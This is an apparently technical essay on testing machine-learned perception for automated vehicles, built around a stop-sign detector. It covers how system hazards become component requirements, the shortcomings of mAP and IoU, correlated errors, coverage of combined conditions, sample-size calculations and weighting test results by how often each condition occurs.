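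The record is much more informative about common outcomes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. This is consistent with the RAND calculation, since a difference that large takes far fewer miles to detect than a 20% improvement. The results apply only to the places where the cars drove. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that those places have almost no snow, and that Waymo's own comparison leaves out motorways.

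Such evidence also arrives late. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, point out that a company has no road record when it first deploys a system, so it has to rely on test results. And a low crash rate doesn't show which part of the car produced it. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics believe comparisons with the average human-driven car mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking.

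Even testing the detector alone couldn't demonstrate an error rate of 1 in 100 million, because that would take about 300 million independent labelled images. But the detector doesn't need such a low rate. In Hawkins's example, it has to find a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames. Testing it on 59 independent images without a miss would show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate was no more than 5%. The car reduces the remaining risk by combining many frames, and the team needs separate evidence that this works.

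### Errors that the system tolerates

Some masked errors are harmless because the system is designed to tolerate them. The National Academies conclude that learned perception will never be perfect and that system design has to allow for this. The stop-sign car tolerates missed frames by giving the decision component many frames of each sign. If a tester failed the detector for every missed frame, the team might reject a safe car or spend its budget fixing errors that would never affect anyone on the road.

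Some component failures can't occur in the finished product. Voas and Miller point out that a module may never receive some of its legal inputs once it is part of a larger system. For example, a detector might fail on very dark frames, but pre-processing would reject those frames before they reached it.

These are good arguments for setting the component's pass mark according to what the system needs, but much weaker ones for relying on system tests alone. A system's tolerance holds only for a particular design and set of conditions.

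The golf cart's design affects whether a perception error shows in its motion. The perception software sometimes judged an object at a safe distance to be too close, and a single false brake signal would bring the cart to a complete stop. Bloomfield and colleagues report a proposal to make the cart react only after several brake signals in a row. With that change, an isolated error would no longer show in the cart's motion, but the perception software would be no more accurate. If someone later lowered the required number of signals to make the cart brake sooner, the false stops could return.

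The conditions in which errors occur matter just as much. If a detector misses 5% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of missing five particular frames in a row is about 1 in 3 million (0.05⁵). But a detector that finds every sign in clear weather and none in thick fog also misses 5% of frames if 1 frame in 20 is foggy. In fog it would miss all five, and the database can't track a sign that the detector never reported. A team that measured masking only in clear weather might find that 1 error in 50 affected the car, even though nearly all of them would in fog. Component test results broken down by weather would reveal the problem before the car drove in fog.

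### What counts as practical

The lowest practical level is not necessarily the smallest piece of software that someone can run. It has to meet four conditions.

To be tested on its own, a component needs inputs and outputs that a requirement can describe. The detector takes in a road image and returns labelled boxes, so a team can write requirements for it. A single layer inside the network returns thousands of numbers, and nobody can say what they should be for a stop sign.

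A test at any level needs an output that someone can judge, which is difficult for a network that steers directly from camera images. Ul Haq and colleagues describe tests that compare the network's steering angle with the one a human driver chose, but several angles may be safe at any moment, and small errors can add up over time. It is easier to judge whether the car stays in its lane, so the lowest practical level for this network may be the car in a simulator.

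**Realistic inputs.** In one of the golf-cart tests, Bloomfield and colleagues put a panel in front of the cart with a picture of a car printed on it. The picture had a lot of white space around it, and the detector often classified the whole panel as a "bed". This result is weak evidence of how often the detector would miss a car on a road. The test used the real cart and sensors, so a higher integration level doesn't guarantee realistic inputs.

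**Acceptable cost** includes the cost of collecting and labelling inputs as well as running the tests. Kalra and Paddock give curtain air bags as an example of a part that suits laboratory testing. Engineers measure properties such as inflation time across a range of temperatures, then use crash tests to see how the bags perform in a collision. This works because an air bag is fairly simple and its operating conditions are easy to define. A road-sign detector operates in far more varied conditions, so even its component tests can become expensive.

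If a level fails any of the first three conditions, its results may be meaningless however many tests the team runs, so a lower level is better only if it still meets all three. For the stop-sign detector, tests on the model file need the fewest resources, but their inputs bypass the code that prepares live camera frames. The lowest practical level for most of its safety evidence is therefore the learned component with its pre- and post-processing.

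## How does a system hazard become a requirement on the component?

A component test might measure the share of stop signs a detector finds in a set of images. The result is evidence of safety only if someone has worked out, from the accident a missed sign could cause, what share the detector must find. A detector that finds 95% of signs may be good enough for one car and dangerous in another, depending on the car's speed, how many frames it captures of each sign and whether anything else would make it stop.

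Safety cases often don't show how a requirement on the component follows from a system hazard. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes a published template that claims the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images. The template doesn't connect the two figures, so a reader can't tell whether the vehicle would still meet the crash limit if the detector scored 80%.

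Under the AMLAS method, requirements on a learned component must control the risk from its known contributions to system hazards, and generic performance measures are not enough (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*). Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is worse than reading it as 30 mph, although an accuracy score counts each as one error.

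### Deriving the stop-sign requirements

Hawkins works from the vehicle down to the detector. He gives the resulting requirements but not the arithmetic behind them, so the figures in these steps are illustrative, apart from the 80 metres:

1. The vehicle's hazard analysis sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Suppose the limit is 0.01, or one sign in 100,000 miles.
2. The team divides this by the number of stop signs the car will meet. If there are 200 per 1,000 miles, the car may miss 1 sign in 20,000.
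3. The car's top speed and its worst braking performance give the stopping distance. A car that travels at 72 km/h and loses 12 km/h each second needs 60 metres.
4. If the detector has to work from 80 metres, the car has 20 metres, or one second, to notice the sign before it must brake. At 10 frames a second, that gives it 10 frames.
5. The system architect decides how many of those frames must contain a detection before the car acts. Here it is 3.

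Hawkins uses this kind of analysis to set three safety requirements (SR1 to SR3), then translates them into two machine-learning requirements (MLR1 and MLR2), which developers can check against a dataset.

| Requirement | What the detector must do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| SR1 | Detect a stop sign on the car's planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres | The car could run the stop line |
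| SR2 | Avoid detecting a stop sign where none exists, with a limit of 99% per frame | Needless braking could cause a rear-end collision or make other drivers overtake suddenly |
| SR3 | Place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position | The car could brake for a sign that applies to a different road |
| MLR1 | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 on stop signs | One score has to stand for SR1, SR2 and SR3 |
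| MLR2 | Meet MLR1 across stated ranges of weather, lighting, obstruction and damage to the sign | A good score in easy conditions would not be enough |

Other people can check the derivation because it is explicit. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, require a detector to identify pedestrians when the car is 50 metres from a crossing. They assume that a car at 60 km/h loses about 20 km/h each second and conclude that it needs around 50 metres to stop. At that rate it would stop in three seconds, after 25 metres. They may have included the other 25 metres to allow for reaction time, but they don't say so. The mistake, if it is one, makes the car safer but the detector's job harder, because pedestrians look smaller at 50 metres than at 25.

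### Misses that come together

SR1 limits the share of frames in which the detector misses a sign, while the hazard analysis limits the share of signs that the car misses. Converting one limit into the other requires an assumption about how the misses are distributed.

Suppose first that they are independent. The car loses a sign if the detector finds it in only 0, 1 or 2 of the 10 frames, and the probability of this is

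*P*(lost) = 0.05¹⁰ + 10 × 0.95 × 0.05⁹ + 45 × 0.95² × 0.05⁸ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁹.

That is about 1.6 signs in a billion, far below the limit of 1 in 20,000. But if the misses are wholly correlated, so that the detector finds a given sign in every frame or in none, the car misses 1 sign in 20, or 10 signs per 1,000 miles, which is a thousand times the limit. Both detectors find signs in 95% of frames, so both satisfy SR1.

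Real detectors fall between these extremes, but even a slight correlation between misses greatly increases the number of signs the car never detects. If just 1 miss in 100 came from signs that the detector never found, because of a faded surface or an overhanging branch, the car would fail to detect about 1 sign in 2,000, which is still ten times the limit.

Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, avoid the problem by assuming the worst. In their example, a car has to brake for stationary objects, and a single detection in time is enough. Since they know little about how errors in successive frames are related, they rely only on the fact that the probability of missing an object in every frame can't be higher than the probability of missing it in the best single frame. If the car meets fewer than one object per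 100 km, and the detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 in that frame, the car will have fewer than one collision per 100,000 km.

This argument holds without assuming independence, but it ignores the benefit of seeing an object more than once. For the stop-sign car, the worst case is slightly worse than 1 in 20 because the car needs three detections. If misses always came in groups of exactly eight, the car could miss 1 sign in 16 while the detector still met the 95% figure.

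A requirement can instead specify the dangerous pattern of errors. Salay and colleagues define a hazardous misperception pattern as a driving situation paired with the sequences of errors that would cause a crash in it. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies their method to a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracking software stops tracking the vehicle after 9 consecutive missed detections, and 5 more misses lead to a crash. So 14 misses in a row are hazardous, though the same number scattered over a minute may have no effect.

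For the stop-sign detector, such a requirement could read, "The detector shall find the sign in at least 3 of the 10 frames before the braking point, failing to do so in no more than 1 approach in 20,000." This requirement follows directly from the hazard analysis, but testing it takes much more data. Showing that the detector finds signs in 95% of frames takes 59 independent images without a miss, while showing that it meets this requirement takes about 59,900 independent approaches without a failure, each to a different sign. The test still needs only the detector and recorded video, but the team has to collect whole sequences instead of single photographs.

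Gauerhof and colleagues do include a limit of this type, requiring that the detector miss a pedestrian in no more than 1 in 5 frames. They chose it because the next component in the car ignores changes that last a single frame. They left testing it for future work because they had no pipeline for following each person through a video.

AMLAS suggests checking requirements through expert review, or by simulating a system that just meets them. A simulation of SR1 is only as reliable as its model of missed detections. If it removed 5% of detections at random, the car would stop at practically every sign and the requirement would look safe. Removing the same 5% in long runs would reveal cases where the car fails to stop.

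### What one score leaves out

MLR1 replaces three requirements with a single number, so its usefulness depends on how that number is calculated. Intersection over union (IoU) compares the detector's box with the correct one by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. Testers count a detection as correct if its IoU reaches a threshold, often 0.5.

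Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that it finds. The detector gives each box a confidence score, and developers choose the cut-off score for reporting a sign. Lowering this cut-off usually raises recall and reduces precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off changes. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of these areas over all object classes.

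A detector can meet MLR1 and still fail SR1. If it finds 90% of signs with no false detections, and misses the other 10% at every cut-off, its average precision is 0.90. SR1 requires 95%, so the detector would meet it only if enough of the missed signs were more than 80 metres away. Average precision also covers every cut-off, but the car will use only one, so a good score doesn't show that the detector meets SR1 or SR2 at that cut-off.

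The link to SR3 is also weak. Suppose a distant sign measures 10 by 10 pixels, and the detector draws a box of 9 by 9 pixels inside it. The IoU is 0.81, which most testers would accept. If the car estimated distance from the size of the box, it would overestimate the distance to a sign 80 metres away by about 9 metres. Conversely, a box shifted sideways by the full width of the sign has an IoU of 0, although the error on the road may be less than 1.2 metres.

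Hawkins recognises that developers have to justify the 0.90 figure. For SR3, he asks them to show that an IoU that violates the mAP requirement also violates the distance requirement. The safety argument depends on the reverse, that any box more than 1.2 metres out of place also fails the IoU test. Otherwise, a detector could pass the test while placing signs dangerously far from their true positions.

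Averaging over classes can hide even larger failures. The dataset in the example has 43 classes of sign, so a detector that scored 0.93 on 42 of them and never found a stop sign would have a mean of about 0.91. This problem does not affect MLR1 if "in detecting a stop sign" means the score is for stop signs alone, but then there is nothing to take a mean over, and a team used to reporting mAP could easily calculate the wrong figure.

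Averages also hide failures at particular distances. Gauerhof and colleagues measured their pedestrian detector's log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over several false-detection rates:

| Height of pedestrian in the image | Log-average miss rate, no obstruction |
|---|---|
| 50–75 pixels | 46.8% |
| 75–100 pixels | 20.2% |
| 100–200 pixels | 8.0% |
| 200–400 pixels | 7.5% |

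The overall figure for pedestrians taller than 50 pixels was 29.0%. The pedestrians who appear smallest are generally the farthest away, and the requirement was to identify people from 50 metres. Most pedestrians in the dataset were much closer than that, so the test had the least data at the distance the requirement specified.

Leaving out difficult cases can have the opposite effect. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks* criticises the usual benchmark for pedestrian detectors because it selects people by their height in the image and how much of them is visible, which can exclude someone who is partly hidden but directly in front of the car. A team can avoid both problems by setting a separate pass mark for each distance and class that matters to the hazard, rather than combining everything into a new weighted average.

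### Ambiguous wording

SR2 says that, where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This has at least three readings:

- The detector must correctly report no sign in more than 99% of such frames. This is probably what Hawkins meant.
- The detector must not report a false sign with a confidence above 99%. Any number of false signs at 98% confidence would pass.
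- The probability of a false detection must not exceed 99%. A detector that invented a sign in 9 frames out of 10 would pass.

Even the strictest reading may be too weak. At 10 frames a second, a 1% false detection rate produces an average of one false detection every 10 seconds. If the car brakes after 3 detections in 10 frames and the errors are independent, it would brake for a sign that isn't there about once every two and a half hours. The errors may not be independent, though, because an advertising board that looks like a stop sign could produce false detections in every frame as the car approaches. Hawkins mentions that a car might check detections against its GPS position, and SR2 probably relies on a safeguard like this.

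A formal language would force the team to choose a reading. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) presents a logic for requirements about where objects are and how they change from frame to frame, including missed detections. One of its examples requires a car's box to overlap itself "for at least 3 frames", which could mean a batch of three frames or three consecutive ones. Software can then check the formal version against recorded data, but it can't determine whether the team chose the right reading, so someone who knows the hazard still has to review it.

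### Gaps in the methods

These weaknesses extend beyond one example. In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) surveyed methods for deriving safety requirements on learned components. They found little systematic work and few concrete ways to trace a component's requirement back to the system's. Retraining makes tracing harder because the component's behaviour changes while its requirement stays the same.

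They also found no agreed definition of robustness. Researchers tend to study one part of it, such as resistance to image noise or deliberate attacks, without considering the wider operating conditions. A requirement that a detector be "robust" therefore has no fixed meaning until the team lists the conditions, as MLR2 does.

Shahbeigi and Hawkins give "pedestrian" as an example of a concept that cannot be defined. For such concepts they recommend partial specifications, which state the properties that matter and leave the rest to the data. But the data also depends on human judgement. In one experiment they cite, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their earlier labels only 81% of the time. Stop signs are much easier to label than web pages, but people could still disagree about a sign that is half hidden or badly faded.

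The survey also criticises AMLAS and SACE, a related method for whole autonomous systems. Both set out what developers need to demonstrate, but neither gives detailed methods for writing requirements or judging whether they are sufficient. Hawkins helped to write both methods, so this is partly self-criticism. The survey's main suggestion is the satisfaction argument, a written explanation of why meeting the lower-level requirements is enough to meet the one above. For SR1, it would have to include the frame rate, the rule of 3 frames in 10 and the assumption about correlated misses, so that a reviewer could challenge each one.

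### Speed and computing power

The derivation also depends on properties that an accuracy test on stored images doesn't measure, such as processing time. If the detector takes 0.2 seconds to process an image on the car's computer, it can handle only 5 of the 10 frames. With independent misses and the same rule of 3 detections, the car would lose about 1 sign in 860 instead of 1.6 in a billion.

Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, call such demands "system-derived requirements". Their examples include throughput, response time and the use of computing resources. Model developers often don't know about these requirements, because many organisations give model development to a separate team or a contractor and nobody passes them on.

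To produce a checklist, Lewis and colleagues collected 163 quality attributes from three standards and two earlier studies, and merged the duplicates into 80 groups. They judged that 44 of these groups could be tested on the component, while 10 applied only to the whole system. After further merging, the final model has 30 attributes in seven categories.

Some attributes that developers can't test on the component alone still create requirements for it. One is co-existence, a product's ability to share a computer with other software without harming that software. The carmaker can turn this into limits on the detector's memory and processing time, which the detector's developers can test. They have to run these tests on the car's own hardware or something close to it, because a detector that runs fast on a development computer may be too slow in the car.

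Lewis and colleagues also surveyed 22 practitioners about which properties they test or ought to test. About 19% of the answers concerned accuracy and similar measures, and about 6% concerned latency. All 22 agreed that considering quality attributes helps to find more problems before a product is in use. This is weak evidence that the checklist works, because the sample was small, the participants were invited and gave only their opinions, and the study didn't compare teams that used it with teams that didn't. The arithmetic above gives stronger support for timing requirements.

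### When the component falls short

Testing also changes requirements. In Hawkins's haze tests, which represent fog, the chosen model kept its mAP above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. Above that level, it no longer met MLR1, so the developers would have to report the limit to the vehicle team.

That team could exclude thicker fog from the operational design domain, but a haze level of 0.5 is a setting in image-processing software. To use it as a limit, the team would have to convert it into something the car can measure, such as visibility in metres, and show that the car detects in time that it is about to cross the limit.

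AMLAS allows a less demanding requirement on the learned component if conventional components provide redundancy. Suppose the car also has a map of stop signs that omits 1 in 100, and that the map's errors are independent of the detector's. The detector could then lose 1 sign in 200 and the overall rate would still be 1 in 20,000. The team would need about 600 failure-free approaches to demonstrate this instead of 59,900, plus about 300 correct entries to support the figure for the map.

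The detector's limit can be relaxed only if the detector and the map fail independently. A temporary stop sign at roadworks is unlikely to be on the map, and it may also be harder to detect because it is dirty, tilted or partly hidden by equipment. The team would have to test the detector separately on temporary signs and hold it to the original limit, because the map offers no protection there.

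## When have the tests covered the requirements and the operating conditions?

Suppose a team tests the stop-sign detector on 50,000 labelled images, and the detector finds nearly every sign. The images include rainy days and dry nights but no rainy nights. Another team drives the finished car for a million miles without a crash, but its drivers always stop work at dusk. Neither team has any evidence about stop signs in rain at night. Driving a real car didn't fill the gap, because the gap came from which images the first team chose and which hours the second team drove. Someone with 59 images of different signs, all taken on rainy nights, would know more about that condition than either team.

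A test set is therefore adequate only relative to a stated list of things it has to cover. *Verification of the learned model*, guidance from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, requires test data to give sufficient coverage whether the tests run in the operating system or on a simulator. Coverage is the share of the list that the tests have exercised, so "100% coverage" has no meaning without the list. The detector's developers need separate lists of safety requirements, operating conditions, and properties specific to learned models, such as robustness, which call for their own tests.

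### From hazard to test result

To cover the requirements, developers first link each one to its tests. MathWorks, which sells engineering software, explains that ISO 26262-6 requires developers to derive a unit's tests from its requirements and keep a trace between the two. A full trace also links each requirement to the hazard behind it. The requirements in this table come from the BSI example, and the tests and results are invented.

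| Hazard | Requirement | Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car runs a stop line by day | SR1: find the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres | 300 images of different signs in clear daylight | 4 signs missed | Pass |
| The car runs a stop line on a rainy night | SR1, under the conditions listed for MLR2 | 20 images of different signs in heavy rain after dark | No signs missed | Inconclusive |
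| The car brakes for no reason | SR2: report no false sign in 99% of frames | 1,000 images of different places without a stop sign | 3 false signs | Pass |
| The car brakes for a sign on another road | SR3: place the sign within 1.2 metres | None | None | Inconclusive |

Three of the four rows have a test, so the team could report 75% coverage, but only two have enough evidence to support a claim. In the rainy-night row, a detector that missed 5% of signs would still have a 36% chance of missing none in 20 images. A team should therefore report both the share of requirements with a test and the share with a conclusive result.

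People usually maintain these links by hand, and the links go out of date as the software changes. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (Arief, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that stores requirements, hazards, operating conditions and test results as data that a computer can check. Developers label each test with the identifier of its requirement, and the tool collects the result whenever the test runs. By default, the tool marks a requirement "inconclusive" rather than "pass" if it has no linked test, or if it has an inconclusive result and no failures.

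Arief and colleagues applied the tool to its own code, which has 36 requirements and 449 tests. The check took about half a second, and on artificial specifications the time grew roughly in proportion to size, up to 10,000 requirements. They also planted defects in the 36 requirements to see whether the tool would flag them:

| Planted defect | Found |
|---|---|
| Escape clause, such as "where possible" | 36 of 36 |
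| Acceptance criteria removed | 36 of 36 |
| Vague terms, such as "fast" | 17 of 36 |
| A second requirement added to the same sentence | 0 of 36 |

SR1 has the defect in the last row, because it requires the detector both to find the sign and to locate it correctly. If a team linked only a detection test to SR1, the tool would report a pass. These results show that automatic tracing takes little effort, but they come from the tool's developers working on their own software. They don't show that the tool helps a team find more faults in a safety-related detector.

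### Deriving test cases

A trace shows that a requirement has a test, but not that the test is good. Hawkins lists four methods from ISO 26262-6 for deriving test cases, and each produces a different kind of test for the detector.

| Method | How testers use it | Test case for the detector | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of requirements | Turn the wording of a requirement into a situation and an expected result | A junction with a red advertising board and no stop sign (SR2) | No stop sign reported |
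| Equivalence classes | Group inputs that the software should treat alike, then test each group | An undamaged sign 40 metres away in heavy rain at night | Sign found |
| Boundary values | Test on each side of a limit | The same sign at 79 and 81 metres (SR1) | Sign found at 79 metres; SR1 sets no criterion at 81 |
| Error guessing | Use experience of what tends to go wrong | A half-hidden sign in fog and low light | Sign found |

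Each method needs some adjustment for a learned component. Eclipse S-CORE's *Verification methods and derivation techniques*, part of the documentation for an automotive software project, explains that one test per equivalence class is enough because the software treats all values in a class the same way. That is reasonable for the code that merges nearby signs in the object database, where any two signs more than half a metre apart take the same branch. But the detector may find one sign in heavy rain and miss the next because a headlight reflects off it, so testers need enough images from each class to estimate a failure rate.

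They also need a different rule for drawing the classes. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) recommends dividing the conditions until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each class. If most of the misses on rainy nights were on unlit roads, the testers would split that class by street lighting. Wiesbrock concedes that teams with realistic resources can hardly do this systematically, so most classes will still mix easy and hard cases.

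Boundary tests reveal less about the detector than about ordinary code. The network has no branch at 80 metres, and a sign at 81 metres looks only about 2% smaller than one at 79. The detector is more likely to worsen gradually as conditions get harder, so the far ends of each range matter most. In Hawkins's example, the team adds extra verification images there.

The results of error guessing depend on who does it. The same team asked domain experts which combinations of conditions are hard for human drivers or had caused problems for earlier automated systems. The problems earlier systems had are probably the better guide, because a neural network can fail on an image that any driver would find easy.

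Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *RBT4DNN*, automate the analysis of requirements with an image generator. They write each requirement as a precondition, which describes the scene, and a postcondition, which limits the output. In their main example, the precondition is a vehicle within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, and the postcondition is that the learned component must not accelerate. The method has four steps:

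1. Label the training images with the terms used in the preconditions.
2. Use the labelled images to fine-tune a generator that makes pictures from text.
3. Give the generator the precondition and collect the new images.
4. Run the component on them and record a fault whenever its output violates the postcondition.

The example requirement is deliberately weaker than the Virginia traffic law it is based on. Ten metres is closer than the law allows, and the requirement forbids the car to accelerate but does not require it to brake. Any violation is therefore a real offence, but a component could pass and still let the car break the law.

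Mozumder and colleagues generated test images for 23 requirements on four datasets, one of them from driving. They report that the images were realistic and diverse, matched the requirements' preconditions and revealed faults. The images often match their preconditions but are not guaranteed to, so someone has to check that a failed image really shows the scene described. The generator also learns what each term looks like from existing images, so its images of rainy nights would be unreliable if the existing ones included none.

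### Combinations of conditions

MLR2 requires the detector to keep its score as six conditions vary. Rain and fog each have four levels, from none to high. Glare is either absent or comes from an angle of 0, 30 or 60 degrees. Ambient light is normal, bright or dark. The sign may be fully visible, 10% hidden or 50% hidden, and it may have no damage, minor damage or severe damage. These levels give 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations.

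Hawkins requires data for every viable combination, which may exclude a few that can't occur. This is stricter than the more common approach, combinatorial testing, in which testers cover every pair or every triple of values. An image showing heavy rain, no fog, no glare, darkness, a clear view and minor damage covers 15 pairs at once. The table has 183 pairs of values. Covering them takes at least 16 images, because rain and fog alone have 16 pairs and an image can show only one of those. Covering all 847 triples takes at least 64 images, because rain, fog and glare alone have 64 triples.

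The case for this shortcut comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST reports that one or two factors caused most of the software failures it examined, and that three or more caused progressively fewer. Its *Combinatorial testing* reports no known failure involving more than six. NIST states that testing all combinations of *t* factors is in some sense equivalent to testing everything, provided that every failure involves at most *t* factors.

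Testing all pairs of conditions is often insufficient, even for conventional software. *Combinatorial Software Testing*, in LogiGear Magazine, gives figures for a web server in which single values caused about 40% of failures and pairs another 30%, so a test of all pairs could have missed about 3 failures in 10. Slides published by NASA call pairwise testing "not enough", and NIST recommends covering combinations of four to six factors. For the six conditions in MLR2, that means between 192 and 1,728 images, which removes much of the reduction in test images that pairwise testing allows.

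The rule may also fit a neural network poorly. A programmer's mistake is usually in a branch that depends on a few variables, which would explain why few factors trigger it. But conditions that make an image harder to read can add up. A detector might recognize a sign despite light fog, light rain, minor damage or dim light, and despite any two of them, yet fail when all four reduce the sign's contrast. The applications covered by the NASA slides include databases, browsers and servers, so they can't show whether detectors follow the rule.

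Pairwise coverage would have closed the gap described at the start, because heavy rain and darkness are a pair of conditions. It would not necessarily include the three-way combination the experts suggested, which was fog, a half-hidden sign and low light. Sixteen images can cover at most 320 of the 847 three-way combinations.

Combinatorial coverage also depends on how the testers divide each condition into categories. In training slides on the method, SBA Research (2019) lists this division and timing among the method's open problems. The BSI table gives no measured value for "medium" fog, so two teams could both claim to have covered it with very different images. Timing matters because a table of still images can't show whether rain hides the sign for one frame or for ten.

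### How many images for each combination

A single image for each combination can reveal a gross failure, but it says almost nothing about a failure rate. If the team wants to claim 95% reliability at 95% confidence, which takes 59 independent images without a miss, the totals grow quickly:

| What the set covers | Minimum with one image each | Minimum with 59 images each |
|---|---|---|
| Every single value | 4 | 236 |
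| Every pair | 16 | 944 |
| Every triple | 64 | 3,776 |
| Every set of four values | 192 | 11,328 |
| Every set of five values | 576 | 33,984 |
| Every full combination | 1,728 | 101,952 |

A good result for a pair of conditions is an average over whatever other conditions appeared in its images. With 59 images of signs in heavy rain and darkness, the team can make a claim about rainy nights like those it photographed. If only two of those images also had fog, the result provides little evidence about foggy, rainy nights.

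Even 102,000 images would not be enough in practice, because a test that allows no misses rejects many good detectors. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of detecting the sign in all 59 images, so it would fail in about 770 of the 1,728 combinations. A detector that missed 5% of signs everywhere would still pass in about 80 combinations by chance.

Wiesbrock gives a standard formula that limits both mistakes. If *p*₀ is the highest acceptable miss rate and *p* is the rate the team expects, the number of images is

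*n* ≥ (*z*₁₋α √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *z*₁₋β √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)))² / (*p* − *p*₀)².

Here α is the chance of rejecting a detector that performs as expected, and β is the chance of accepting one at the limit. Each *z* is the bell-curve value for the matching chance, which is 1.645 for 5%. With *p*₀ at 5%, *p* at 2.5% and both chances at 5%, the test needs about 606 images. Testing every combination this way would take just over a million images.

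Few teams could collect that many, so most have to decide where the evidence should be strongest. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 links the decision to risk. For lower-level requirements, the test data should include each major risk factor and combinations for serious ones. For middle-level requirements, the data should in principle include every pair. At the high level, the team sets the standard for each risk separately and may require triples or more. If the team can't find enough data for a case, it may relax the standard, but it must then record the gap and check that case individually against the original standard in system integration tests.

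This last rule is a sensible use of system-level tests because it gives them a stated gap to fill. The rule works only if the system test can produce the missing condition. For example, driving the car on clear afternoons won't supply missing images of foggy, rainy nights. The team should also set its stopping rule before testing starts. Otherwise, it could keep adding easy images until the score passed.

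### Weighting by frequency

A test set that covers rare conditions well contains a far higher proportion of them than the car will meet, so its raw score doesn't predict performance on the road. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% if those numbers are reversed. With the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, its accuracy is 90.7%.

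The remedy is to calculate a miss rate for each condition and weight it by how often the car meets that condition. If *w*ᵢ is the share of stop signs the car meets in condition *i* and *p*ᵢ is the miss rate there, the overall rate is the sum of *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ. These figures are illustrative:

| Condition | Share of test images | Share on the road | Signs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 25% | 80% | 1% |
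| Dry night | 25% | 15% | 3% |
| Rainy day | 25% | 4% | 4% |
| Rainy night | 25% | 1% | 40% |

The raw miss rate of 12% would fail a limit of 5%, but the weighted rate of 1.81% would pass. The weighted rate is the better estimate of how many signs the detector will miss over a year, but it hides the fact that the detector misses two signs in five on rainy nights. Weighting by frequency also leaves out severity, and a miss on a wet road may be worse because the car needs longer to stop.

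The team should therefore publish the weighted rate and also hold each dangerous condition to its own limit. Wiesbrock makes the same argument about detecting people on railway tracks. If a system misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million, its average miss rate is about 1 in 100 million. That average would meet a limit of 1 in 100 million, but the system would miss dark-skinned people twice as often as the limit allows.

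Weighting can't make up for a condition with no tests. If the team has no images of rainy nights, it knows only that the other three rows contribute 1.41% and that the rainy-night row adds between 0 and 1 percentage point. It can report a range of 1.41% to 2.41%, but it can't say whether the detector works on rainy nights at all.

The weights are difficult to obtain because conditions depend on one another. In the table, 5% of signs appear in rain and 16% at night. If rain and darkness were independent, 0.8% of signs would appear in both. But the two totals alone allow any figure from 0% (if it never rained at night) to 5% (if it rained only at night). With six conditions and 1,728 combinations, nobody can estimate every share directly.

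Wiesbrock's September 2026 report describes a way to build such a model. The modeller lists the objects and conditions in the ODD and divides each into classes. The modeller then enters how common each class is and describes the main dependencies as functions, such as how temperature changes with the season. An algorithm uses these to calculate the probability of every combination of classes, and testers draw their cases from the resulting distribution. If a team already has test results, it can assign each test to a combination and reweight the results.

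The report demonstrates the modelling on part of an automatic train's ODD, including weather, track, signals and road crossings. This is evidence that a person can describe a complicated domain without filling in thousands of probabilities by hand. Records from real operation are still needed to show that the probabilities are right. Wiesbrock also reports earlier experiments in which even rough statistical models did better than combinatorial test sets, although the published example is simple.

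Wiesbrock uses those experiments to argue for drawing tests in proportion to frequency. That is right for estimating an overall rate but wasteful for finding rare dangers. If rainy nights are 1% of the sample, the team would need about 5,900 images to get 59 of them. It can instead collect those 59 deliberately, test the common conditions in whatever numbers they need, and weight the results by frequency afterwards. Hawkins similarly advises against balancing the verification set the way developers balance the training set.

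### German roads and synthetic rain

All these calculations assume that an image labelled "heavy rain" or "stop sign" resembles what the car's camera will see. The BSI example is clearly weak on this point, because the images come from Germany although the car will drive in the UK, and the team made some of the rain and glare with generative AI.

Hawkins accepts the German images because the camera that took them has the same resolution as the car's and comparable performance, and because the team removed signs that don't exist in the UK. However, the images still lack signs that exist only in the UK, and the surroundings differ. Stop signs are very similar in the two countries, but British drivers keep to the left, so signs mostly stand on the other side of the road. Mirroring the images would move the signs but also reverse their lettering.

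A smaller set of labelled images from British roads, taken with the car's own camera, would be better evidence. If the detector found all of 59 different British stop signs, or missed 1 of 93, the team could claim 95% reliability in the conditions photographed. It could then compare the British and German miss rates under each condition. Similar rates would justify using the larger German set for combinations of conditions too rare to photograph again in Britain. To check the camera's effect separately, the team could photograph the same signs with both camera models and compare the two results for each sign.

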